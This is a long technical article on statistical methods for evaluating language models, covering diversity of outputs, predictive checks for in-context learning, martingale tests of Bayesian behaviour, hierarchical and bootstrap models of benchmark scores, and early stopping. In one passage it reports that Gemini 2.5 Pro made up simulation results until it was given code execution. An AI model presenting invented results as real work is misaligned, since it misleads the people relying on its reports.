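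The evidence favours requiring human-like variation for some uses but not for all. A simulated survey is wrong if it gives answers in the wrong proportions, even if each answer is sensible. A person who asks for one story may not care whether the next person gets a similar one, but a magazine that receives thousands of them might. It is harder to decide how much variation to require on questions about values. On conversations about contested topics, the Think version of Olmo 3 lost 78% of its variety, but Karouzos and colleagues point out that their measure can't identify which viewpoints disappeared.

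Researchers can remove mistakes from the human answers before comparing them with the model's. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 items and explained their choices, then judged all the explanations anonymously, including their own. This helped to separate errors from reasonable disagreement. In the example with three answers, suppose the judges reject the answer that 20% of people gave. The remaining human shares become 62.5% and 37.5%. The model that chose those two answers 90% and 10% of the time would then be at a distance of 0.275 instead of 0.4, so about a third of its apparent error came from avoiding a mistake that people make.

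## Can a predictive check tell whether a model suits the examples in its prompt?

Users who can't train a model on people's answers often put a few examples in the prompt instead. Given some film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and one new review, a language model will usually supply the missing label. Researchers call this in-context learning. It works for some tasks but not others, and Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, proposed a predictive check to tell which tasks it works for.

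The main language experiments used Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model now several generations old. When the prompt contained labelled film reviews, the model answered "negative" every time for a review that complained of too many conflicts in the story. In another experiment, the prompt contained labelled pairs of medical questions, and the task was to classify a new pair as similar or different. The model wrongly answered "different" half the time for two almost identical questions about dementia.

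### A posterior that the model never states

On the Bayesian reading of in-context learning, the model has a prior over tasks, and the examples in the prompt turn it into a posterior. A well-known version dates from 2022. As *Learning Source Structure* (2026) summarises it, the training data are a mixture of hidden concepts, and the model implicitly infers which concept produced the prompt. If $f$ is the task and each example $x_i$ consists of a query and its answer, the model's prediction is

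$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int p(x_{n+1} \mid f)\, p(f \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\, df.$$

A language model supplies only the left-hand side. The grounds for believing in the right-hand side come from a theorem that the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930. It concerns exchangeable observations, whose joint probability stays the same when their order is shuffled. For any endless exchangeable sequence, there is a latent variable $f$ with a prior $p(f)$ such that

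$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid f)\; p(f)\, df \quad \text{for every } n.$$

A model whose predictions are exchangeable behaves as if it had a prior over tasks. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, point out that exchangeability applies to whole examples, such as question-and-answer pairs. Shuffling the pairs should not change the probability the model assigns to them, though the order of words within each pair still matters. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the prior includes the user's task, so a check is needed.

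We can recover the hidden posterior by generating data. Suppose a sequence of ten 0s and 1s contains three 1s. With a uniform prior on the chance of a 1, a Bayesian model gives a probability of 4/12, or 1/3, that the next observation is a 1. We can draw that observation, add it to the sequence, predict again, and continue for thousands of steps. The share of 1s in the run will settle at some value. If we repeat the whole process many times, the settled values will have a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.13, as draws from the posterior do. We can therefore use long runs of generated data in place of the latent variable.

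### The generative predictive p-value

An ordinary PPC would draw a task $f$ from the posterior and use it to simulate and score data. Jesson and colleagues replace $f$ with a long list of examples. The user puts $n$ real examples, $x^n$, in the prompt and holds out others, $x^{\text{test}}$.

1. Let the model write a further example, both query and answer, and add it to the prompt. Repeat until the prompt contains $N$ examples, called $x^N$.
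2. Keep $x^N$ fixed and draw $n$ more examples from the model, independently of one another. These form the replicate, $x^{\text{rep}}$.
3. Calculate the loss $g$, the average negative log-probability per token, for the replicate and for the held-out examples, both given $x^N$.
4. Repeat all of this $M$ times, starting each time from the $n$ real examples.

The generative predictive p-value is the probability that the replicate has at least as high a loss as the held-out examples:

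$$p_{\text{gpc}} = P\big(g(x^{\text{rep}}, x^N) \ge g(x^{\text{test}}, x^N) \mid x^n, x^{\text{test}}\big).$$

The share of the $M$ runs in which this happens estimates its probability. A low value means that the model assigns much higher probability to its own examples than to the real ones. If the value is below a chosen threshold, the user concludes that the model is unsuited to the task.

Jesson and colleagues prove that as $N$ goes to infinity, this p-value equals the one from a PPC that compares the model with held-out data. The proof uses Doob's theorem, under which enough data from a task will identify it if three conditions hold. The first two are technical. The sets of possible examples and tasks must be complete, separable metric spaces, and the probability of any set of examples must be a measurable function of the task. The third is identifiability, which means that different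 tasks must produce different distributions of examples. The log-likelihood must also have a finite average magnitude under the prior, and the model's distribution is assumed to be exchangeable or close to one that is. The theorem doesn't specify how large $N$ must be, and Jesson and colleagues leave the error at finite $N$ to future work.

They also test a short version that skips step 1 and uses only the $n$ real examples as context. It takes less computation, but it can't separate uncertainty about the task from variation within the task. Suppose two models both predict that the next number will follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the first model, the posterior puts the mean very close to 0, and numbers vary around the mean with a standard deviation of about 1. In the second, numbers vary around the mean with a standard deviation of only 0.01, but the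 posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of about 1. If the held-out number is 0.5, the short version gives both models a p-value of 0.62. The full version gives the first model 0.62 and the second about 0.006, because 0.5 is very improbable under almost every mean drawn from the second model's posterior. The full version can show when the prompt contains too few examples to identify the task.

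### How well it predicted failure

Jesson and colleagues tried the check on three kinds of data.

| | Suited to the model | Not suited | Examples in prompt | Generated in step 1 | Runs ($M$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical functions | Functions of a kind used in training | Functions of another kind | 2–200 | 200 | 40 |
| Images | House numbers | Handwritten digits, photographs of objects | 2–8 | 8 | 100 |
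| Language | Film reviews, news topics | Medical question pairs, whether one text implies another | 4–64 | 10 | 20 |

For functions and images, they trained models from scratch with an architecture based on Llama-2, so they knew which data would be unfamiliar. For language, they used the published Llama-2 7B and sorted the tasks by its error rate. That rate was far below random guessing on the first two tasks and only slightly below it on the others.

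They tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.5. On functions, both versions predicted suitability better than chance at every threshold. On images, both were right more than two thirds of the time, which is the score for calling everything unsuited. On language, the full version was right more than half the time at every threshold, and so was the short version except with few examples and a low threshold. Across the three kinds of data, the short version raised fewer false alarms and the full version missed fewer unsuited tasks. The full version with a threshold of 0.05 was generally the most accurate. (With only 20 runs, the p-value is always a multiple of 0.05, so on language the thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05 amount to the same rule.)

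On functions, the short version's false alarm rate stayed close to the threshold as the prompt grew, while the full version's fell. Low p-values from the full version also went with larger prediction errors on familiar functions, which suggests that some of its "false" alarms were useful warnings about short prompts. Generating more examples in step 1 brought the full version's p-value closer to that of a known Bayesian model. With 2 generated examples it resembled the short version's, and with 100 it was much closer to the correct value.

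The results were different for Gemma-2 9B, the newer of the two language models, which was released in 2024 and which Jesson and colleagues tested on film reviews and medical questions. The full version, which is the one backed by the theorem, raised many false alarms at every threshold, and only the short version clearly separated the two tasks.

Even where the check worked, it may not have detected wrong answers. The loss covers every token of an example, and the label is usually only a small part of the example. Suppose a model gives each of two labels a probability of one half. Its loss on the label is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, whether the label is right or wrong and whether it came from a person or from the model. Such labels can't lower the p-value. If Llama-2 was guessing this way on the medical questions, the low p-values must have come from something else, probably the wording of the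 questions. Unfamiliar wording and wrong answers may occur together in many tasks, but four language tasks are too few to show how often.

### Do language models behave as if they had a posterior?

Step 1 relies on a property that every exchangeable model has. In the sequence with three 1s out of ten, the predicted probability of a 1 was 1/3. If the model generates a 1, its next prediction rises to 5/13, and if it generates a 0, the prediction falls to 4/13. The average is

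$$\frac13\times\frac{5}{13} + \frac23\times\frac{4}{13} = \frac13,$$

the same as before. The generated observation came from the model, so it contains no new information and can't change the prediction on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property:

$$p(x_{n+k} = x \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = p(x_{n+1} = x \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \quad \text{for all } k \ge 1.$$

An exchangeable model must satisfy the martingale property, which means its predictions stay the same on average as it generates more data. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a model can ignore the order of its prompt and still violate this property. For example, a model that predicts a 1 with probability $n/(n+1)$ after $n$ observations ignores their order, but its predictions drift upwards as it generates more data.

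Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a drug trial of 100 patients to show why the martingale property matters. Halfway through, the company uses a language model to fill in the other 50 results and decide whether to stop early. If the model lacks the martingale property, the invented results shift the expected result without any new data. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) raises the same concern about simulated surveys that add one respondent at a time to the prompt. Later respondents may differ from earlier ones in a single run, but the average over many runs should not change.

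Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave the models 50 random 0s and 1s, had them continue the sequence, and compared the drift in the continuations with the range expected from a Bayesian model. Most models stayed within the range when the continuations were 25 observations long, though GPT-4 often did not. Violations were more frequent in continuations of 100. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated it when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

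Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' implied uncertainty shrank as the prompt grew. It shrank more slowly for Llama-2 7B and GPT-3.5 than for a Bayesian model, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. They conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. They used only synthetic data because they needed to know the right answer.

The theorem behind the generative predictive p-value requires a very long completed prompt, but a longer prompt gives the model more chances to go wrong. If each generated example has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 10% after 10 examples and 87% after 200. Chat models may be worse still, since *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that they fail to sample correctly even when the prompt states the target distribution.

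Transformers trained specifically for Bayesian prediction do much better. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer trained on a known mixture of tasks matched the ideal Bayesian predictions almost exactly. *Position* (2025) applied the martingale test to similar models and found that their predictions drifted slightly over the first few steps, then stabilized. Jesson and colleagues trained models of this kind on numerical functions, so the theory probably fits those experiments better than the language ones.

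Ordinary language models are also sensitive to the order of the examples. In *Order Matters* (2025), test scores varied with a standard deviation of about 0.020 on average when the same examples were reordered, compared with 0.023 when different examples were chosen. According to *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), adding examples reduces this sensitivity on simple classification tasks, but not when the examples contain worked reasoning.

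### How much do the violations cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian but argue that the more useful question is how much worse their predictions are as a result. Let $b$ be the correct Bayesian prediction, $q_o$ the model's prediction when the examples are in order $o$, and $\bar q$ its average over all orders. Then

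$$\mathbb{E}_o\, D(b \,\|\, q_o) = D(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0,$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence and $J$ is the cost of using one arbitrary order. Suppose the correct probability is 0.5 and the model gives 0.6 for half of the orders and 0.4 for the other half. The average is exactly right, and the cost of using a single order is only 0.02 nats per prediction.

After 256 random 0s and 1s, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was 0.020 bits higher than that of ideal predictions. With four possible symbols, the excess was 0.039 bits. Chlon and colleagues mixed in a 1% share of uniform predictions to rule out extreme losses. The model's predictions were also closer to Bayesian predictions than to the raw frequencies in the prompt, especially with few observations. The excess loss can be larger, though. When models answered questions from a set of documents in arbitrary order, averaging the predictions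 over different orders reduced the loss by 0.10 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B.

This is a good defence of using a language model to predict the next real observation, but a weaker one of step 1, where the model repeatedly conditions on its own output. *Learning Source Structure* also warns that a good average loss does not by itself establish Bayesian behaviour.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over the first five or so answers and then settled. On a set of commonsense questions, the settled probabilities gave 50% accuracy, compared with 78% when the model answered directly. Starting the list with five answers drawn independently reduced the drift and restored the accuracy to 78%. Kim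 and colleagues note that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Their test also repeats one question, whereas step 1 requires a new query each time.

Newer models can calculate a posterior when the prompt asks for one. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave several models descriptions of eight invented protein classes, a prior, and the exact probabilities of various measurements. The models updated their probabilities badly without step-by-step reasoning, but Gemma-4-31B matched the exact calculation when it reasoned step by step. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results until it was allowed to run code, and then its answers were close to correct.

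The model works out these posteriors in text, over a list of hypotheses given in the prompt. They don't show that its next-token probabilities follow a posterior over unstated tasks, which the generative predictive p-value requires. Reasoning also makes that p-value harder to compute, because finding the probability of an answer would mean adding up its probability over every line of reasoning that might lead to it.

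### What the p-value means without a posterior

If a model isn't exchangeable, the p-value may not correspond to any prior or posterior. The short version can still be interpreted as a comparison between held-out examples and examples the model writes when given this prompt, and a very low p-value is evidence that the two sets differ. The result applies only to the order in which the prompt lists its examples, so the check is worth repeating with several orders.

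A low p-value from the full version is more ambiguous. The task may be unfamiliar, the prompt may be too short, or the generated examples may be poor. If a model starts repeating itself in step 1, for instance, its replicates will be very predictable and the real examples won't be, so the p-value will be near zero even for a task the model does well. This might explain the false alarms with Gemma-2 9B. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025), which relies on the same Bayesian interpretation, shuffles the examples in the context and filters out generated data that don't behave as a Bayesian model's would. Similar precautions might help here.

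This check, like the holdout check, can pass a model whose predictions are too broad, so a high p-value doesn't show that the model is good. A model that gave the same probability to all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats per token on any text, so every replicate would tie with the held-out examples and the p-value would be 1. Jesson and colleagues describe a milder case with the short version, where the mismatch became apparent only after about 100 examples.

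A capable model can also fail the check. Jesson and colleagues call a model capable if, given enough examples, nearly all its answers are valid, even if it always gives the same one. But the p-value compares distributions, so a chat model whose output became less varied in post-training may fail even if it answers correctly, because it assigns higher probability to its own examples than to those written by people.

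For tasks with clear right answers, a simpler test is to count how many held-out examples the model gets right. Out of 50 two-choice questions, a model that guesses will get about 25 right, give or take 3 or 4, while one with 90% accuracy will get about 45. The p-value would be more useful for open-ended tasks, where nobody can simply count correct answers, but all the language tasks in these experiments were classification. Before relying on the p-value for open-ended work, a user could compute it for tasks where people have already judged the same model's answers, and use those results to choose a threshold.

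## How should repeated test results be modelled?

The test results behind a score are rarely independent, because a model may attempt the same question several times, questions belong to subject areas, and several models usually answer the same questions. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), who present *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, argue that most reports of test results ignore this structure.

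Treating repeated runs of the same question as independent can make a score look far more precise than it is. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions ten times each and passes 80% of the 1,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points. But if the model always gets the same 80 questions right, the repeats add no information about how it would do on other questions, and the standard error is 4 points.

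### A multilevel logistic model

Analysts usually describe right-or-wrong results with logistic regression, which works with the log odds of success, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and 80% has log odds of 1.39. Let $y_{mqr}$ be 1 if model $m$ answers question $q$ correctly on run $r$, and 0 if it doesn't. If question $q$ belongs to area $a$, a multilevel model is

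$$y_{mqr} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_{mq}), \qquad \text{logit}(p_{mq}) = \alpha + \beta_m + \delta_a + \gamma_q + \kappa_{ma},$$

$$\delta_a \sim N(0,\sigma_\delta^2), \quad \gamma_q \sim N(0,\sigma_\gamma^2), \quad \kappa_{ma} \sim N(0,\sigma_\kappa^2).$$

- $\alpha$ is the log odds for an average model on an average question.
- $\beta_m$ is the ability of model $m$ compared with the average model.
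- $\delta_a$ is how easy the area is for all the models.
- $\gamma_q$ is how easy the question is compared with others in its area.
- $\kappa_{ma}$ is the model's particular strength or weakness in the area.

All runs of one model on one question share the probability $p_{mq}$, so they do not count as evidence about different questions. With $\alpha = 1.39$, an average model gets an average question right 80% of the time, and a model with $\beta_m = 0.5$ gets it right 87% of the time. On a harder question with $\gamma_q = -1.39$, their rates are 50% and 62%. The same difference in ability raises the rate by 7 percentage points on the average question and by 12 on the harder one.

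The three terms with shared distributions are called random effects, and the others are fixed effects. Together they make a generalized linear mixed model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, for example, gives each prompt a random effect to allow for repeated runs. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific papers, using fixed effects for models and questions and a random effect for each paper. Four of the language models did not differ detectably from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

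That result doesn't show that the models were equally good. The outcome in the formula is the answer itself, so two models could say yes equally often and still disagree about most of the papers. The formula also has no term like $\kappa_{ma}$, so a model that said yes more often to one question and less often to another could look average.

### Partial pooling

The shared distributions produce partial pooling, which is easiest to follow with counts. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks overall, and its success rates on different families of tasks follow a Beta distribution that carries as much weight as 20 observations. This is equivalent to starting each family with 16 successes in 20 attempts. After $x$ successes in $n$ further attempts, the estimated rate is

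$$\frac{16 + x}{20 + n}.$$

A family with 5 successes in 10 attempts has an estimate of $21/30 = 0.70$, and one with 10 in 10 has an estimate of $26/30 \approx 0.87$. The estimates differ by 17 percentage points, compared with 50 for the raw scores. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate would be 0.55, because a family's own results count for more as they accumulate.

The right amount of pooling depends on how much the families differ, and a posterior predictive check can test whether the model gets this variation right. Suppose there are 20 families with ten tasks each, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. To make a replicate, we draw 20 success rates from the shared Beta distribution, simulate ten results for each, and calculate the standard deviation of the 20 scores. The replicated standard deviations centre on about 0.15 and vary by about 0.03, so the observed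 0.25 is much higher than the model predicts. The model underestimates how much the families differ and pulls their estimates too far towards 0.80.

A shared distribution with the weight of about two observations would reproduce the real spread, and the estimates for the two families would become 0.55 and 0.97. Estimating the strength of pooling from the data makes this correction automatically, but the model then passes the check on the spread almost automatically too, as the Gamma-Poisson model did with the variance check. Counting the families with perfect scores, or predicting the scores of families left out of the fit, would be more informative.

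### HiBayES

In the first example in *HiBayES*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated success rates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). If every question counts equally, the overall score is about 78%, because most questions test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two domain scores. That is a sensible summary if coding and reasoning matter equally, but a simple average of the two scores would give much the same answer.

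Luettgau and colleagues also warn that conventional standard errors are much narrower than their own intervals, but they compare a range of one standard error with a 95% interval. The standard error of the coding score is about 1.4 points, so the conventional 95% interval runs from 44% to 50%, almost the same as theirs. With thousands of questions, the two methods also agreed that GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two of four benchmarks.

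The hierarchical approach contributed more on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Four models attempted each task about ten times per setting, and they mostly passed every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial model fits this pattern badly because it uses the same success rate for every task. With a rate of 50%, only 0.2% of tasks would have ten identical results. A beta-binomial model draws each task's rate from a Beta distribution. Beta(0.1, 0.1), which has most of its weight near 0 and 1, also has a mean of 50% but gives ten identical results for 77% of tasks.

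Luettgau and colleagues compared three analysis models with WAIC, a score that estimates how well each would predict new data. The beta-binomial model with terms for reasoning effort scored better than binomial models with and without those terms. They take this as evidence that reasoning effort affects success. But the best model differs from the simplest in both its distribution and its reasoning-effort terms, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The estimated effects are more direct evidence. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty level, and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not clearly on hard ones.

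The best of the three may still fit poorly, as Box warned about such rankings. *HiBayES* mentions posterior predictive checks but does not cover them. A natural check would compare the number of tasks with ten identical results in the real data with the number in simulated data.

Under one of the framework's rules, two models count as equivalent when the 95% interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This rule is unsafe. Suppose one model gets 8 of 10 questions right and another gets 800 of 1,000. The first interval runs from roughly 48% to 94% and the second from 77% to 82%, so the models would count as equivalent, even though the first model's true success rate might be only 55%. It is safer to calculate the posterior for the difference between their success rates and check whether it lies within a margin chosen in advance.

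### Other ways to respect the structure

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples, with replacement, from the existing data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions for texts written by a set of people. A cluster bootstrap resamples the people and keeps all the texts of each person it draws. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples each drawn person's texts. The same methods can apply to test results, with questions or subject areas in place of people.

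The accuracy of bootstrap intervals depends heavily on which levels of the data are resampled. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulates tests of agents that operate computers, using success rates based on real results. When the bootstrap resampled only the runs, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true overall score 17% of the time. Resampling the agents' starting configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding the scenarios raised it to 95%. So a method can account for the structure of the data without being Bayesian.

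*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, the UK institute's 2026 paper, compares four methods: simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual questions, a cluster bootstrap, and hierarchical Bayesian models. The first two gave biased estimates that could make models appear to differ when they don't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchical structure, but its estimates changed considerably with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

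This stability is useful when each run is expensive, but it comes partly from pooling, which pulls small samples towards the average. Stable estimates can also be wrong, since a method that always estimated 50% would be perfectly stable whatever the true rate.

### Which accuracy?

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings of "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is a model's success rate on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its success rate on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the study, which tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

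The two quantities can have very different uncertainties. Let $\sigma_B^2$ be the variance of success rates between questions and $\sigma_W^2$ the average variance between runs of the same question. With $n$ questions and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma_W^2}{nR}}_{\text{benchmark accuracy}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nR}}_{\text{generalized accuracy}}.$$

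Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 questions with ten runs each, with $\sigma_B^2 = 0.12$ and $\sigma_W^2 = 0.04$. The 95% margin is 0.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 4.9 points for generalized accuracy. With 100 runs per question, the margins would be 0.3 and 4.8 points. Extra runs barely narrow the margin for generalized accuracy, so narrowing it substantially would require more questions. A three-point lead over another model could be clear on this benchmark but uncertain on similar questions.

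Buyers and regulators usually want to know generalized accuracy, but it depends on a population of questions that nobody has listed. Benchmark designers write and select questions instead of drawing them at random. If they chose unusually tricky ones, the interval would not reflect that.

NIST's summary of the study, *New Report*, says that mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. Mixed models also estimate each question's difficulty. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the estimates. An evaluator could use such results to look for faulty questions.

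Mixed models can also separate consistent from inconsistent failure. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task differed more between questions, but less between runs of the same question, than results on the logic task. Taking the majority answer across runs would probably help more on the logic task, as with the erratic model in the first section.

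### Splitting the variance across languages

Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, used a similar method to study why models do better in some languages than others. They tested seven models with published weights on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Their starting point is a model for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $t$ in language $\ell$:

$$\text{score}_{mt\ell} = \mu + \tau_t + \alpha_\ell + u_m + \varepsilon_{mt\ell}.$$

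Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $\tau_t$, $\alpha_\ell$ and $u_m$ are the effects of the benchmark, language and model, and $\varepsilon_{mt\ell}$ is the residual. The language effects had a standard deviation of 7.8 points on tests of understanding and 8.8 on tests of reasoning. When Uppadhyay and colleagues added facts about each language, such as its script, family and distance from English, these explained 79% of the variance between languages on tests of understanding and 92% on tests of reasoning. This left an unexplained standard deviation of about 3.6 points on tests of understanding.

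A fuller statistical model includes interactions, which allow a language model to be unusually good on a particular benchmark or in a particular language. On tests of understanding, differences between language models accounted for 66.7% of the variance. On tests of reasoning, the largest share, 46.3%, came from the interaction between language model and benchmark. A language model's average reasoning score is therefore a poor predictor of its score on any one of these benchmarks.

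These percentages apply only to the chosen models and benchmarks. The models ranged from 3.5 billion to 122 billion parameters, and models closer in size would probably differ less. The reasoning tests combined mathematics problems requiring written solutions with multiple-choice questions about common sense, which may explain why the models' rankings changed so much between benchmarks.

### When to stop testing

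If repeated runs of a question agree, an evaluator can save money by running it fewer times. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents software from the UK institute that decides this during a test. It calculates a 97% credible interval from $\theta_L$ to $\theta_U$ for a success rate and stops when

$$\theta_U - \theta_L < 0.05.$$

The software applies such a rule to each question and to the whole group, where a hierarchical model pools the results. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the width by five before the comparison, so that it doesn't stop before a rare success can appear.

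The rule requires results to be exchangeable within each group and questions to be in random order. If the easy questions came first, a model might pass them all, and the test could stop with a score that is far too high.

Pilditch tried the software in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten runs per question. The software would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full scores by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, and 2.2 points at most, so the later runs barely changed the score on these benchmarks. Both scores used the same limited set of questions, so comparing them doesn't measure how close either was to generalized accuracy.

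The test can also stop before it reaches the requested precision. A simple calculation for independent results gives about 360 runs for an interval width of 0.05 when the success rate is 5%, but about 1,900 when it is 50%. Because such numbers can be impractical, the software also stops the test when the interval has almost ceased to narrow. An evaluator should therefore report the final width along with the score.

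### Checking the analysis model

All these estimates depend on an analysis model that may be wrong. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, checked their model by simulating whole groups of players. Mentalization means working out what others believe. In one experiment, 67 people and seven groups of AI agents played a game as employees, choosing each round whether to work or shirk while an algorithm chose whether to inspect.

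Sohail and colleagues fitted several hierarchical models of how the players made decisions. In reinforcement learning, players favour choices that have been rewarded before. In influence play, they also consider how their own choices affect what the opponent expects. For each group, the researchers picked the model that best predicted individual choices.

They then drew 2,000 sets of parameters from that model's posterior and used each to simulate a full group, with as many players and rounds as the real group. For each simulated group, they compared the average rate of working, rate of switching between choices, and payoff with those of the real group. A model passed on a feature if more than 97.5% of the differences were smaller than 0.05. The table gives the results for five groups. "GPT-4.1, prompted" had to predict the opponent's choice before making its own.

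| Players | Best-predicting model | Working, real | Working, simulated | Switching, real | Switching, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 0.336 | 0.352 | 0.455 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 0.014 | 0.662 | 0.004 | 0.066 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.048 | 0.591 | 0.044 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | Influence play | 0.466 | 0.436 | 0.696 | 0.687 |
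| GPT-5 | Influence play | 0.343 | 0.324 | 0.531 | 0.426 |

The reinforcement learning model predicted DeepSeek's choices better than the other models did, but agents simulated from it worked 66% of the time, while the real ones worked 1.4% of the time. The predictive score measures how well the model predicts each choice from the real history before it. In a simulation, each choice becomes part of the history for later ones, and the simulated agents gradually drifted towards working. For the same reason, errors in a language model's long outputs may not show up in held-out likelihood.

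The fixed margin of 0.05 keeps a model from failing over a trivial error just because the sample is large. About 95% of the simulated human groups had switching rates between 47% and 49%. The real rate was 45.5%, so an ordinary posterior predictive check would have rejected influence play over a gap of about two points. But a fixed margin doesn't suit every rate equally well. An error of five points is small when the real rate is 45%, but it is several times DeepSeek's entire rate of working.

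Group averages also don't show whether the simulated players differ from one another as much as the real ones do. The AI agents in each group were copies of one model with the same prompt, and the estimated variation between them was close to zero. Sohail and colleagues first used the same priors for the agents as for people, but the group estimates were unstable, so they switched to a more informative prior for the AI groups. Running fifty copies can measure precisely how one model behaves with one prompt, but it isn't equivalent to testing fifty different people.

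### The case against hierarchical models

NIST says that mixed models require more assumptions than simple averages, and claims better precision for them only when they are well specified. The logistic model above, for instance, assumes that question effects are normally distributed. Most GAIA tasks were either always passed or always failed, so an analyst should check that assumption before relying on the narrower intervals.

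Critics also object that priors are subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that writing a prior down lets others criticise it, and that analysts often know something in advance, such as how similar models performed. They recommend simulating data from the prior to check whether the prior is reasonable.

In their first two examples, the prior for the spread between domains is concentrated below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. A spread of 0.1 would mean that success rates near 80% typically differ by only 1.6 points, and the shared distribution would carry as much weight as about 600 observations. The family with 5 successes in 10 would then be estimated at about 0.80 instead of 0.70. The prior did little harm in the coding and reasoning example because thousands of results outweighed it. With ten results per domain, the prior might outweigh the data, so the analyst should repeat the analysis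 with a wider one.

Bayesians and frequentists disagree more deeply about what an interval should guarantee. Suppose the family with 5 successes in 10 really has a success rate of 50%. If the shared distribution counts for as much as 20 observations, the family's 95% interval runs from about 53% to 85% and excludes the true rate. A Bayesian can reply that such families are rare if the shared distribution is right, and that pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average. A frequentist wants a method whose intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time for every family, including unusual ones. That standard is safer when the unusual family is the one that matters, for example because it measures a dangerous capability.

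Arawjo (2026) chose the frequentist approach for evalstats, a software package for test sets of fewer than 100 items, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. He notes that mixed models are hard to fit to such small samples and picks methods by how they perform in simulations. A frequentist interval by Bonett and Price, for the difference between two models on the same right-or-wrong questions, had better worst-case coverage than a Bayesian alternative and ran much faster. He advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items because most were too narrow. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

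For a single success rate, evalstats uses the Wilson interval. If a model passes all three runs of a task, the simplest textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100%. The centre of the Wilson interval is the success rate after adding about four imaginary results, half of them successes. For 10 successes in 10 this gives 0.86, close to the 0.87 from partial pooling, but for 5 in 10 it gives 0.50, while partial pooling gives 0.70. The estimates differ because the Wilson method always pulls towards 50%, whereas partial pooling pulls towards the average of the other families.

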